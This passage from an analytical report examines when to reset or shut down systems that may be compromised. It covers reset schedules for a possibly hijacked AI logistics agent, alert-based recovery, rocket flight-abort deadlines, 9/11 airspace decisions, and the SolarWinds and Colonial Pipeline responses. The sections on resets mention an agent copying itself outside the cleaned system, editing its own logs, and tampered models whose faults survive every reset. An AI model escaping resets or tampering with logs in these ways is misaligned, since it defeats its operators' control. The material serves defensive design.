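More frequent resets reduce the loss to the attacker but increase the loss from resetting. The payoff is highest when a/(2d²) = k, so the best reset rate is d = √(a/(2k)). At that rate, the two losses are equal.

With one attack every 30 days and a reset cost of half a day, the best rate is 0.183 resets a day, or one about every 5.5 days. The table compares this with other schedules:

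| Reset every | Lost to the attacker | Spent on resets | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 3.3% | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| 5.5 days | 9.2% | 9.1% | 18.3% |
| 7 days | 11.7% | 7.1% | 18.8% |
| 14 days | 23.3% | 3.6% | 26.9% |
| 30 days | 50.0% | 1.7% | 51.7% |

A weekly reset is almost as good as the best schedule, so the company can pick a convenient day. The company also doesn't need to know the attack rate precisely, which helps when attacks leave no trace. If attacks actually come every 15 days and the company still resets every 5.5 days, it loses 27.4%, compared with 25.8% on the best schedule for that rate.

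Reducing the work lost to each reset helps far more than fine-tuning the schedule. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues recommend virtual machines because staff can restore one from a clean copy in a couple of minutes, instead of wiping a physical computer and reinstalling everything. If the logistics company lost about seven minutes of the agent's work per reset, it could reset the agent every 13 hours and lose less than 2% in total.

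### When a player should give up

A reset gives the defender control only until the next attack, on average for half the interval between attacks. If attacks come more often than once every 2k days, that control is worth less than the reset costs, and van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender should stop resetting. For the logistics company, that threshold is one attack a day.

In the game, a resource the attacker controls is worth nothing to the defender but does no further damage, so a defender who gives up leaves it to the attacker. A compromised logistics agent, however, can do a lot of damage. Suppose that each day under an intruder's control costs the company ten times what a day of the agent's work is worth. The loss to the attacker is then 10a/(2d), the best interval falls to 1.7 days, and total losses reach 58% of the agent's value. At thirty times, even the best schedule costs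 as much as the agent earns, and above that the company should switch the agent off.

The company can also deter the attacker by resetting often enough to make attacks unprofitable. If each attack costs the attacker the value of two days of control, attacking is profitable only if it brings more than two days of control on average. Resetting slightly more often than every four days keeps the average below that. The company then spends 12.5% on resets and loses nothing to the attacker, which is better than the 18.3% in the table. It has to keep resetting, though, because the attacker would return if it stopped.

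This works only if the attacker knows how often the company resets. If each side chooses its rate without knowing the other's, the game has an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own rate. With these costs, the company resets every four days and the attacker still attacks every 16 days. The company loses 25% and the attacker just breaks even. The company may therefore gain by announcing how often it resets the agent, as long as it doesn't reveal the times.

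Whoever has the higher cost per move gets a payoff of zero in equilibrium. If a break-in costs the attacker less than a reset costs the company, the company can't solve the problem with a better reset schedule and has to make resets cheaper or attacks more expensive. Bowers and colleagues suggest splitting sensitive data across several servers, so that an attacker has to break into all of them to read it.

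### Regular or random timing

Regular resets are best when neither player learns anything about the other's timing. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, for any given average rate, a periodic schedule with a random start does better than drawing the intervals independently from a continuous probability distribution. Random timing produces some long gaps, and an attack is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. If the company reset the agent at random moments, still every 5.5 days on average, an attacker who struck every 30 days would control it about 18% of the time instead of 9%.

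However, attackers can often find out when a reset happened. Someone with a stolen password can check whether it still works by trying to log in. An attacker who knows the timetable can break in immediately after each reset and keep control almost all the time. Bowers and colleagues therefore criticise the common policy of changing passwords every 90 days and recommend randomising the intervals.

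One way to randomise is to make a reset equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one was. The attacker then can't use the time of the last reset to predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best response is to attack at regular intervals or not attack at all. If the company resets every 5.5 days on average and an attack must gain two days of control to break even, the attacker should attack about every seven days, which gives it control 56% of the time. That is bad for the company, but much better than losing the agent almost completely.

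An attacker who learns the reset times can attack straight after a reset and control the agent for the whole interval instead of half of it. To drive out such an attacker, the company has to reset the agent every two days instead of every four. It then loses 25% of the agent's value, whether the resets are regular or random in this way.

Combining fixed and random waits can cost less. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues had the defender wait a fixed time after each reset and then a random time. When an attack cost four times as much as a reset, as it does here, the best mixture they found drove the attacker out and cost the defender about 14%. For the logistics company, that would mean waiting 2.4 days and then a random time averaging 1.1 days. Van Dijk and colleagues did not establish which random schedule is best overall.

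### Acting on uncertain signals

Most intrusions probably leave some sign, even an ambiguous one. A defender who sees such signs can do better than resetting on a timetable. Van Dijk and colleagues found that any feedback about the opponent helps a player, but left open many questions about how to use it. *QFlip* (2019) proposes using reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, to decide when to move.

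Operations research has a similar problem called machine replacement. The owner of a machine can't see whether it has worn out and has to judge from imperfect signs when replacing it would cost less than running it. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) treats recovery from intrusions the same way. Its system, TOLERANCE, runs a service as several copies on separate computers. A controller on each computer counts security alerts and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that an attacker has compromised its copy. It then either waits or replaces the copy with a fresh one.

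They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best policy is to replace the copy whenever this probability reaches a threshold. The main condition is that serious alerts become more likely during an intrusion. In their experiments, each minute of undetected compromise counts as twice as bad as a replacement, so a controller that considered only the current minute, as in a single decision, would act at a probability of 50%. The best threshold is lower because the controller decides again every minute, and a compromise it ignores now will probably still be there at the next decision.

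Hammar and Stadler also schedule replacements as a backup, so every copy is eventually replaced even if it never sets off an alert. The threshold for replacing a copy early rises as its scheduled replacement approaches, because there is less to gain from acting early.

They tested the system on real servers against ten types of intrusion. The results below are for a service that started with three copies. "Available" means few enough copies had crashed or been compromised for the service to give correct answers.

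| Policy | Average time from compromise to recovery | Service available | Share of time on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (TOLERANCE) | 1.4 minutes | 99% | 9% |
| Replace every 15 minutes | 6.1 minutes | 97% | 6.5% |
| Replace every 25 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 93% | 4% |
| Never replace | No recovery | 8% | 0% |

The threshold policy responded four to six times as fast as the timetables, though the paper's text calls the difference an order of magnitude. It also replaced copies more often, about twice as often as the 25-minute timetable. The comparison of availability is not quite fair, because TOLERANCE could add new computers to the service and the timetables could not. The difference in recovery time is better evidence for using alerts.

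The intrusions were also fairly noisy. Most began with a network scan, and several involved repeated password guessing, which security software is good at noticing. An intruder who causes no alerts would leave the estimated probability low, and only the scheduled replacement would remove the intruder. An attacker can also exploit the policy by triggering floods of false alerts, which make the controllers keep replacing healthy copies. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge this weakness and leave it to future work. They also assume that the attacker can't reach the controllers, which run in a protected part of each computer, but a company that lets its agent edit its own logs can't assume this.

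### When a reset does not restore control

So far, every reset has been assumed to work, as in the basic game, but van Dijk and colleagues mention a variant in which a reset restores control only with some probability. Suppose each of the logistics company's resets has a 50% chance of removing an intruder. The intruder then keeps control for one and a half intervals on average, instead of half of one. If the company reset every 5.5 days, the intruder would be in control about 27% of the time instead of 9%. The company should reset more often, about every 3.2 days, and its total loss would then be about 32%.

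This calculation assumes that a second reset has a fresh chance of success, but often it doesn't. Van Dijk and colleagues describe another variant in which the defender can either patch a computer cheaply or reinstall its software at greater expense. Patching removes an attacker who used a publicly known flaw, but not one who used a flaw that nobody else knew about. If the defender keeps patching against the second kind of attacker, it pays every time and never regains control.

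The same is true of an AI agent whose fault is in the model itself, since every fresh copy has it too. The best reset rate is then zero. TOLERANCE's method of finding a good state doesn't help either. A fresh copy takes its data from other copies that agree with one another, and Hammar and Stadler vary the software between copies so that one attack is unlikely to compromise them all. But if a company runs ten agents on one tampered model, all ten have the same fault, so their agreement doesn't show that their state is good.

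Resets also fail if the agent has put a copy of itself, or working passwords, somewhere the company doesn't clean. The game assumes that one player holds the entire resource, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025) keeps this assumption when it extends the game to include insiders. An escaped copy breaks the assumption, because the company can control its own server while the copy runs elsewhere. An incomplete clean-up of the original system can also undo a reset. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, a clean-up left usable material behind.

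Finally, the game models attackers who want to keep control, whom van Dijk and colleagues distinguish from attackers with a one-time goal. An intruder who needs ten minutes to send a fraudulent payment doesn't care if the company resets the agent that evening. Against that intruder, a limit on what the agent can pay without a person's approval protects the company better than any reset schedule.

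## Rockets and aircraft that may no longer be under control

When a launch team loses tracking data from a rocket, it may have only seconds to decide whether to destroy it, too little time to find out what went wrong. Launch teams therefore set a rule before the launch. Analysts work out how long the rocket could fly without tracking before it could endanger anyone, and if the data haven't returned by then, the team or an onboard computer ends the flight. On 11 September 2001, American officials had no such rule for hijacked airliners and had to improvise with thousands of aircraft in the air.

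### When the tracking data stop

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States. According to its guidance for launch companies, *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), when data about a rocket in flight are lost, the cause is often harmless. A receiver may drop out briefly, as expected, or a radio link may fail while the rocket flies normally. The rocket may also have broken up already, leaving nothing to destroy. But the fault that cut off the data may also be sending wrong positions to the guidance system, or the rocket may have veered off course or partly broken up and left a motor flying by itself.

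In May 2017, Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket was four minutes into its flight from New Zealand when ground equipment lost contact with it. Safety officials ended the flight, as their procedures required. In August, Rocket Lab reported that a contractor had misconfigured the ground equipment. The company's own receivers had shown the rocket flying normally the whole time.

In January 2018, an Ariane 5 took off from French Guiana on the wrong heading. About nine minutes later, a ground station in Brazil failed to pick up its signal because the rocket was off its planned path. The loss of signal was caused by a real fault, but the rocket was otherwise working and put both its satellites into orbit, though not the intended one. The FAA gives this flight as an example of a mission that should continue if the unplanned path poses an acceptable risk to the people below.

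Destroying a working rocket is also dangerous. The rocket would have flown on to orbit, but its wreckage falls where there may be ships and aircraft, even over the open ocean. The rule therefore has to protect the public from false alarms as well as from runaway rockets.

### Working out the deadline

What matters is where the wreckage would land, because a rocket that has turned keeps its sideways speed as it falls. Suppose a rocket is climbing over the sea when its data stop. If it broke up on its planned path, the nearest debris would land 25 km short of a coastal town, after falling for 100 seconds. Now suppose that a stuck engine nozzle pushes the rocket towards the town at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. Ignoring wind and air resistance, after t seconds:

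- the rocket has moved 10t² metres towards the town
- it is moving towards the town at 20t metres per second, so its wreckage will drift another 2,000t metres during the fall

The debris reaches the town when 10t² + 2,000t = 25,000, which gives t = 11.8 seconds. The rocket has moved only 1.4 km sideways by then, so people watching from the ground might not think it was heading for the town.

Analysts repeat the calculation for many possible failures. In the FAA's method, they simulate each one from the last normal state and discard any in which the rocket tears itself apart before it becomes a danger:

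| Acceleration towards the town | Time until debris could reach it | Does the rocket hold together? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 41.4 seconds | Yes |
| 10 m/s² | 22.5 seconds | Yes |
| 20 m/s² | 11.8 seconds | Yes |
| 40 m/s² | 6.1 seconds | No, it breaks up after 2 seconds |

The shortest time left is 11.8 seconds. It doesn't come from the sharpest turn, which breaks up the rocket while the debris would still land 17 km short of the town. If the command to end the flight takes a second to work, 10.8 seconds remain, which analysts round down to a deadline of 10 seconds.

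The deadline changes during the flight. If the rocket has climbed high enough for its wreckage to fall for 300 seconds, the same sideways push endangers the town after 4.1 seconds, and the deadline is 3 seconds. When the data stop, a timer starts with the deadline for that moment.

The FAA then asks the company to check against false alarms. The deadline should be long enough to cover, with 99% confidence, the time the signal normally takes to return after a harmless interruption. In the example, both deadlines pass if that takes 3 seconds, but the later one fails if it takes 5, and the company then has to refine its analysis, move its safety limits or change the mission. The deadline itself is based only on the worst survivable turn, however unlikely, much as it would be under the minimax rule. The 99% check takes probability into account, so that sound rockets aren't routinely destroyed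 because of harmless interruptions.

The right action also depends on where the rocket was when the data stopped. If it had already strayed too far to achieve any of its objectives, the team should end the flight at once, unless the debris would fall on a populated area. If the data stops while the rocket is flying normally over people, the team should generally wait until it should have passed them before ending the flight. Once the rocket has reached orbit, the team has no reason to destroy it over lost data.

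### The rule in US law

For years, US regulations prescribed this calculation. Section 417.219 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defined the "data loss flight time" as the shortest time under thrust in which a rocket could go from normal flight to a state where its debris could reach a protected area. A companion section, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Launch safety rules* (2008), required the safety system to end the flight no later than when that time ran out. The same section also covered rockets that nobody had been able to track since lift-off. Launch companies needed at least two tracking sources before lift-off and at least one verified source throughout the flight.

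These sections are no longer in force. Their replacement, Part 450, took effect in March 2021, and both sets of rules applied for five years. Licences under the old rules expired by 9 March 2026, and the FAA's *Legacy Regulations* scheduled the removal of the old parts from the code for 10 March. The FAA (2026) confirmed on 17 March that all licensing now takes place under Part 450.

The new rule sets the aim and lets the company choose the method. Larson, Ricketson and Wilde (2021), in *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development*, say it replaces several sections of prescriptive requirements with one section of performance requirements. Under section 450.108 (eCFR, *Safety criteria*), a company's safety limits must account for the possible loss of valid data. If tracking data are invalid and further flight could violate a limit, the safety system must abort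 the flight by the method the company worked out beforehand. The company must describe its abort rules, including their numerical criteria, when it applies for a licence.

The FAA's guidance still lists the old calculation as one acceptable method. A company can also set the deadline by when the rocket could leave the range of useful missions, or by when its debris could first threaten an area outside the company's control. Whichever method the company chooses, the regulation requires it to design its limits to avoid an abort that would put the public at more risk than continued flight.

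The details may change again, because the FAA proposed new flight abort rules on 5 November 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, one would clarify when an operator must abort, and another would let operators switch the abort system off and on again during certain phases of a flight. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, gives 9 December as the deadline for comments, so section 450.108 still applies as written for now.

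### Automatic termination and false triggers

When a safety officer on the ground makes the decision, the officer is usually the largest source of delay. Officers tend to take longer when the rocket looked normal until the failure. The FAA therefore wants companies to measure officers' reaction times in simulations, with noisy data and different kinds of failure, and to include the delay in the limits. It also distrusts rules that rely on judgement, such as ending a flight that is "obviously erratic". Such rules are useful for failures that nobody foresaw, but the FAA recommends numerical limits for foreseeable ones.

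An autonomous flight safety system removes the officer from the decision. A computer on the rocket reads the rocket's position and speed from sensors, compares them with limits stored before launch, and ends the flight if the rocket crosses a limit or the data-loss timer runs out. The system needs no radio link to the ground, so a mistake like the one that destroyed the Electron wouldn't affect it. But the computer can lose its own sensor data, and it has no second set of receivers unless engineers have provided one.

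The computer may also have too little data on where the rocket was when the signal stopped. Some systems check only whether the rocket is inside its safety limits, not whether it is on course, so they have to treat it as if it were already at the limit. In the example, suppose the limit is 8 km short of the point where debris would reach the town. A rocket at the limit could endanger the town in under 4 seconds, which leaves a deadline of 2 seconds after allowing for the delay. If the signal normally takes up to 3 seconds to return, the system will sometimes destroy working rockets.

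Moving the limit back to 15 km would lengthen the deadline to 5 or 6 seconds. But the rocket would then have less room to stray harmlessly before the computer destroyed it for crossing the limit. Giving the computer better information about the rocket's course avoids this trade-off, which is why the FAA prefers it. The FAA also lets companies write rules for partial data loss, so that a flight can continue if the remaining data show that the rocket is still flying normally.

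Late in a rocket's flight, an abort would protect nobody and would scatter debris in orbit, and a false trigger would still be expensive. Operators therefore usually switch the abort system off shortly before the rocket reaches orbit, after checking that the rocket is working properly and on course.

The opposite failure can also happen, when a destruct system doesn't stop a rocket in time. The FAA lets companies assume that a system built to its strictest standard works 99.9% of the time, but they must still count the harm from the remaining 0.1%. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the rocket kept tumbling in one piece for about 40 seconds after the destruct charges fired. A 10-second deadline would be no use if the rocket took 40 seconds to break up.

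Regulators can be this strict because an uncrewed rocket is only property, and its price is small compared with the harm it could do to a town. A company needs an abort system if the worst foreseeable failure would, on average, kill or seriously injure more than one person in every thousand such failures, unless the rocket has proved reliable enough to satisfy the FAA. The comparison between aborting and continuing covers only the risk to the public. It leaves out the rocket's price and the people on board, although designers can build in a delay that lets part of the vehicle, such as a crew capsule, get clear first.

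### The order to land on 11 September 2001

Nobody could use such a timer on an airliner, because destroying the plane would kill everyone on board. The United States had a plan for hijackings in 2001, but not for the kind that happened on September 11. According to the 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, the plan assumed that a hijacked plane would be easy to identify and wouldn't try to disappear. It also assumed that officials would have time to pass requests up through the FAA and the military, and that the hijackers wouldn't use the plane as a weapon.

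The rule for rockets works no matter why the data stopped, because it depends only on how fast the rocket could reach people. The hijacking plan relied on an assumption about what hijackers wanted, and it failed when that assumption was wrong. A decision made in advance can therefore be worse than none if the people following it don't notice that its assumptions have failed.

The Commission's report shows how little officials knew at each step. At 8:24 that morning, a controller in Boston heard a transmission from American Airlines Flight 11 that he couldn't make out. His colleagues replayed the tape, but they didn't report that a hijacker seemed to have said "planes," in the plural, until about 9:03, as a second plane hit the World Trade Center. Controllers in New York closed their airspace within minutes.

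At 9:25, with another airliner missing, the FAA's national command centre stopped all take-offs in the country, but planes already in the air kept flying. At 9:42 the centre learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as its national operations manager, then ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. It was the first order of its kind, and nobody knew how many more planes had been hijacked. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

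The order came too late to stop the known attacks. Hijackers had already taken United Airlines Flight 93, the last of the four planes, which crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. Nobody has shown that the order prevented a fifth hijacking. But it was reasonable given the evidence at 9:42, and it made the remaining planes easier to assess, because any that did not land as ordered would stand out.

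The shutdown was also expensive. US airspace stayed closed to most commercial flights until 13 September, and Congress soon gave the airlines $5 billion to cover losses from the shutdown and the months after it. Travel was disrupted far beyond the United States, and dozens of airliners landed at Gander, a small town in Newfoundland. Still, diverted passengers could go home a few days later.

### Shooting down the wrong aircraft

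Officials also considered shooting down aircraft, which nobody could reverse. The Commission found that sometime between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to engage an aircraft thought to be approaching Washington. It was Flight 93, which had already crashed, but controllers were following its projected path and didn't yet know. At about 10:30, people in the White House shelter believed another aircraft was only a few miles away, and Cheney authorised fighters to engage what turned out to be a medical helicopter.

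There had been other false reports. At 9:21, more than half an hour after American 11 had hit the World Trade Center, the FAA told the military that the plane was still flying and heading for Washington. Boston controllers also suspected that Delta Flight 1989 had been hijacked, partly because it was a Boeing 767 that had left Boston for the west, like two of the hijacked planes. It had not been hijacked, and it landed safely in Cleveland.

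The officers directing the fighters over New York and Washington received the shootdown authority but didn't pass it on, because they weren't sure how the pilots should act on it. The pilots had orders only to identify suspicious aircraft, so leaders in Washington believed they had a defence that didn't exist. But false reports were arriving all morning, and the same confusion may have protected people on a harmless aircraft.

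### Korean Air Flight 85

Korean Air Flight 85 came closer to disaster later that day. The Boeing 747 was carrying about 200 people from Seoul to New York, with a planned refueling stop in Anchorage. According to a reconstruction USA Today published in August 2002, the crew exchanged text messages with the airline about the day's events, and one message included the letters "HJK", an abbreviation for hijacking. The company that carried the messages was looking for signs of further attacks, and it alerted the authorities in case the crew was secretly asking for help.

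Two F-15 fighters took off to follow the plane. Controllers in Alaska tried to find out whether the crew was in trouble, and the plane then began to transmit 7500, the code for a hijacking. The crew had apparently mistaken an exchange about the code for an instruction to set it.

In Anchorage, the governor of Alaska ordered people out of large hotels and government buildings. Lieutenant General Norton Schwartz, who commanded the region's air defences, was prepared to have the airliner shot down if it threatened a target. Controllers directed the plane away from the city towards Whitehorse, in Canada's Yukon Territory, and the crew complied. Jean Chrétien, then Canada's prime minister, later said he had agreed in principle to shooting it down if necessary. The plane landed at Whitehorse with its fighter escort, and armed police found that there had been no hijacking.

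Until then, every signal had an explanation on either assumption:

| Signal | If hijackers were on board | If the plane was sound |
|---|---|---|
| "HJK" in a text message | The crew was secretly asking for help | The crew was discussing the news |
| The 7500 code | The crew was confirming the hijacking | The crew thought it had to set the code |
| The turn away from Anchorage | The crew still had control, or the hijackers were biding their time | The crew was following instructions |

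The first two signals weren't independent. Controllers questioned the crew because of the text message, and that questioning seems to have led the crew to transmit the code. Someone who learned only that the crew had mentioned a hijacking and then transmitted the code would have been far too confident that the plane had been hijacked. A commander needed to know exactly what the controllers had said before the code appeared. An assurance from the crew would also have been weak evidence that the plane was safe, since a hijacker could have dictated it.

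The turn was better evidence, because the planes hijacked that morning had ignored controllers' instructions. It still didn't prove that the crew was free, since hijackers could have obeyed for a while to avoid the fighters. But it took the plane away from a city, so the diversion was a no-regret measure, meaning a step worth taking whether or not hijackers were in control.

A rough calculation shows how much the diversion changed the decision to shoot. Suppose a hijacked plane would kill all 200 people on board and 1,000 on the ground. Shooting it down would kill the 200 whether or not it was hijacked, while letting it fly on would kill 1,200 if it was hijacked and nobody if it wasn't. Shooting would therefore save lives on average only if the probability of a hijacking was above 200/1,200, or about 17%. Over nearly empty country, where only 10 people on the ground might die, that threshold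 rises to 200/210, or about 95%. The diversion raised the threshold even if the commander learned nothing from it about who was flying. These figures probably favour shooting too much, because some hijackers want to land and passengers may retake a plane, as those on Flight 93 tried to do.

Sliney could ground about 4,500 aircraft, nearly all of them safe, without finding out which ones were dangerous, because a false alarm only delayed a flight. Shooting down a safe airliner would have killed everyone on board, so a commander needed strong evidence about that particular plane. With fighters following Flight 85, he could wait for that evidence and try to divert the plane, as long as it did not come too close to a target. Like the analysts who set a rocket's deadline, he had to work out how long he could wait before it would be too late to prevent harm.

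## The SolarWinds directive and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown

After a break-in, an organisation usually learns that someone has got into its computers well before it learns how far they went. Much of the US government was in this position in December 2020, and Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, was in it in May 2021. Both cut systems off before they knew how far the intruders had got. The agencies lost a SolarWinds monitoring tool for a while, whereas Colonial stopped a 5,500-mile pipeline and thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel.

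### What agencies had to disconnect

SolarWinds, a Texas software company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Orion collects data from much of a network and often stores passwords for the machines it monitors. Intruders got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion, and from March 2020 some official updates carried a backdoor, or hidden way in. Once a customer installed one of these updates, the backdoor sent a short signal to a server the intruders controlled. The intruders then chose which networks to go further into. An agency that found the tainted update therefore knew that intruders could have entered its network, but not whether they had.

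The security firm FireEye published its discovery of the backdoor on 13 December 2020. The same night, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal civilian networks, ordered agencies to act. The law lets it do so when a serious threat is "known or reasonably suspected", so it didn't have to show that intruders had reached any particular agency. Under CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01*:

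- Agencies with trained staff and the right tools first had to copy the memory or operating systems of their Orion servers, as evidence. Agencies without them went straight to the next step.
- Every affected agency had to disconnect or switch off the suspect versions of Orion immediately. It also had to block outside traffic to and from any machine where anyone had installed Orion.
- By noon the next day, agencies had to report any known signs of the intruders and confirm that the servers were off.
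- No agency could reinstall Orion, even with a new patch, until CISA allowed it.

CISA later explained what it meant by "disconnected". If someone could copy the server's memory, the agency running it should unplug it from the network but leave it on, because switching it off would erase the memory. Otherwise, the agency should switch it off.

CISA did not estimate how likely it was that intruders had entered any given agency. It reasoned that they were already exploiting Orion, that agencies used it widely, that a successful break-in would be grave, and that disconnecting it was the only known remedy. Disconnecting it also causes fairly little disruption, because an agency can keep working without Orion, although its staff lose their view of the network just when they are searching it for an intruder.

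Some of these disconnections turned out to be unnecessary. On 18 December, CISA narrowed the suspect range to a short list of versions and cleared the rest. Agencies with the cleared versions had kept uncompromised software offline for five days.

### Machines treated as compromised without proof

The original order covered much more than the Orion servers. Once an agency had removed every intruder account and foothold it could find, it had to treat all the machines Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild them from trusted sources, and reset every password that Orion used or stored. The sequence mattered because an intruder who still has a working account can get back into a rebuilt machine.

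For an agency that monitored most of its network with Orion, this could have meant rebuilding most of the network. On 6 January 2021, CISA replaced the requirement with rules that depended on the evidence:

| Category | What the agency knew | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It had never used a tainted version | Update Orion and tighten its security to keep using it |
| 2 | It had used one, but an examination found nothing beyond the backdoor's first signals | Report to CISA, then rebuild Orion completely and reset every account it had used |
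| 3 | It had used one, and there were signs that intruders had gone further | Keep the servers disconnected, and consult CISA before rebuilding anything |

An agency with a tainted version could reach Category 2 only by showing that the intruders had gone no further. If it couldn't carry out a forensic examination, it had to search for known signs of the intruders. An agency that couldn't do a competent search either could not count a lack of evidence in its favour. It had to "assume breach", report the incident and arrange for someone else to examine its systems.

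CISA stopped the worst-affected agencies from rebuilding. Wiping a server to rebuild it also wipes evidence of where the intruder went next, and rebuilding one server achieves little while the intruder holds others.

Agencies that were allowed to reconnect had to install a new operating system and a fresh copy of Orion on dedicated machines with no connection to the public internet. They had to isolate old backups so that nobody restored the backdoor by mistake. They also had to store logs on a separate system for at least 180 days, actively monitor them, and install further updates within 48 hours.

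The fresh copy of Orion came from SolarWinds, whose updates had caused the problem. The National Security Agency examined the new version and confirmed that the known malicious code was gone. CISA still warned that the intruders had been inside the build process long enough that they might know of other weaknesses in the code. An agency could restore the new version as its known-good state, but "known-good" meant only that an outside expert had checked it for one known fault. CISA required each agency to assess and accept the remaining risk.

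Removing intruders who had moved beyond Orion took much longer than disconnecting it. In April 2021, CISA gave affected agencies until 16 July to complete its instructions, or 90 days from discovery if they found a compromise later. SecurityWeek reported that the clean-up involved cutting networks off from the internet for three to five days, and that CISA warned that a partial clean-up could leave intruders with long-term undetected access. Agencies didn't need to know who the intruders were to disconnect the servers, and the US government didn't publicly attribute the intrusion to Russia's foreign intelligence service until 15 April, four months after the first order.

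### Eighteen thousand installations, about a hundred break-ins

Up to 18,000 organisations installed the tainted update. In February 2021, Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response, said that the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly one victim for every 165 installations. The rate for the update may be lower, because the intruders also used routes unrelated to Orion. It may also be higher, because the count includes only break-ins that somebody found.

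If every organisation that installed the update disconnected Orion, about 164 did so unnecessarily for each one that had been exploited. That is more than the 105 false alarms per compromise at which the logistics company in the earlier example would break even. The higher ratio may still have been justified, because an agency that unplugs a monitoring tool probably loses much less, relative to the harm it might prevent, than a company that takes its dispatching agent offline.

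The average of 0.6% also understates the risk to the agencies that received CISA's order. The intruders were spies choosing among 18,000 networks, and government departments interested them more than most businesses did. CISA's directives cover roughly 100 civilian agencies. Even if all of them had installed the update, nine compromised agencies would mean a rate of about 9%, 15 times the average.

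Rebuilding every monitored machine is harder to justify at either rate, so CISA's later categories seem right. CISA required any agency with a suspect version of Orion to disconnect it, but required the most disruptive clean-up only where there was evidence of further intrusion.

### Assuming breach

Security specialists also use "assume breach" for a permanent approach to system design, in which an organisation plans as if an intruder were already on its network, even when it has no sign of one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the US government's security guidance, adopted this assumption in its 2020 publication on zero trust. Under zero trust, a computer has to prove its identity for each service, even when it is already inside the organisation's network, and gets only the access it needs.

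An organisation that takes this seriously divides its network into sections, so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the next. It keeps logs where an intruder can't alter them and practises restoring from backups. In most organisations these measures are worthwhile even if no intruder ever gets in, because they also limit the damage from mistakes and dishonest staff. But staff have to log in more often, old equipment may not support the new checks, and someone has to maintain the barriers between sections.

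The assumption would be ruinous as a rule for daily operations, because if the logistics manager assumed every morning that the agent was compromised, the company would shut it down every day. Designers can use the assumption to work out how much harm a compromised agent could do and how to reduce that harm while keeping the agent working.

A harder problem is deciding when to stop assuming a breach after a real alarm. An organisation can always imagine a better-hidden intruder, so it could search forever. CISA dealt with this by setting a standard of evidence for Category 2, which let an agency rebuild and resume work without proving beyond all doubt that its network was clean.

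### Stopping the pipeline

Colonial Pipeline moves about 100 million gallons of petrol, diesel and jet fuel a day from refineries on the Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor. Before 2021, it had stopped the entire pipeline only once, for a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium, when people feared that computers would mishandle the date. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount (2021), in *Hearing Before the United States Senate Committee on Homeland Security*, described what happened on Friday 7 May:

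- **Just before 5:00 am:** An employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted files and wanted money for the key.
- **Shortly afterwards:** The employee told the supervisor of the control centre, who ordered the pipeline to stop.
- **About 5:55:** Staff began the shutdown.
- **6:10:** They confirmed that the whole pipeline had stopped, with its 260 or so delivery points in 13 states and Washington, DC.

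The supervisor didn't need Blount's permission. Everyone at Colonial, including operators in the field, had authority to stop work if they thought the system was unsafe. This reduces the personal risk that might make a manager wait, because an employee who stops work for a false alarm has only followed company policy.

Blount's main reason for the shutdown was to keep the malware out of the separate network that controlled the pumps and valves, if it hadn't already got there. Nobody knew where the attack had started or how far it had spread. When a senator asked whether Colonial had stopped the pipeline purely as a precaution, Blount replied that a "one percent chance" that the controls were compromised would have justified the shutdown, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

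Colonial also had to consider a physical attack. Its employees drove more than 29,000 miles inspecting the 5,500-mile pipeline and read pressure gauges by hand. They kept the fuel under pressure so the pipeline could restart faster, and within hours they were running some local lines manually.

Blount decided that evening to negotiate, and the company paid 75 bitcoin, worth $4.4 million, the next day. The ransom note had demanded $4.8 million, doubling to $9.6 million later. Blount didn't yet know how much of the network the attackers had damaged, and checking the backups took days, so he paid to have another way to recover if the backups failed. The decryption key worked imperfectly, and Colonial told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in writing that its backups had been critical. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin.

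The pipeline began to restart on the evening of Wednesday 12 May, after a shutdown of about five and a half days. By then motorists had been panic-buying petrol, some filling plastic bags with it, and one senator put the number of stations without fuel at nearly 16,000. The federal government relaxed limits on lorry drivers' hours and loads so that more fuel could travel by road.

At the hearing a month later, Blount said that investigators had found no confirmed evidence of the attackers in the control systems, and that DarkSide didn't usually target such systems. The attackers had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial hadn't meant to keep the account in use, and the experts who tested the company's defences hadn't found it.

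### Whether the shutdown was necessary

The supervisor's decision looks prudent given what the company knew at 5:55. Staff could stop the pipeline in 15 minutes without damaging it, and ransomware can spread through a network faster than anyone can examine it. Faulty control systems are also dangerous on a fuel pipeline, because operators who can't trust their instruments may not notice a leak. In 1999, a petrol pipeline ruptured in Bellingham, Washington, while its operators' control computers were barely responding. The fumes and the fire that followed killed three people.

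Blount's figure of 1% is harder to defend for the whole closure. Suppose sabotage would have shut the pipeline for N days, and a precautionary closure of 5.5 days would have prevented it. Counting only days of closure, the precaution was worthwhile if the probability of sabotage was above 5.5/N. That threshold is 1% if sabotage would have shut the pipeline for 550 days, and 10% if it would have shut it for 55.

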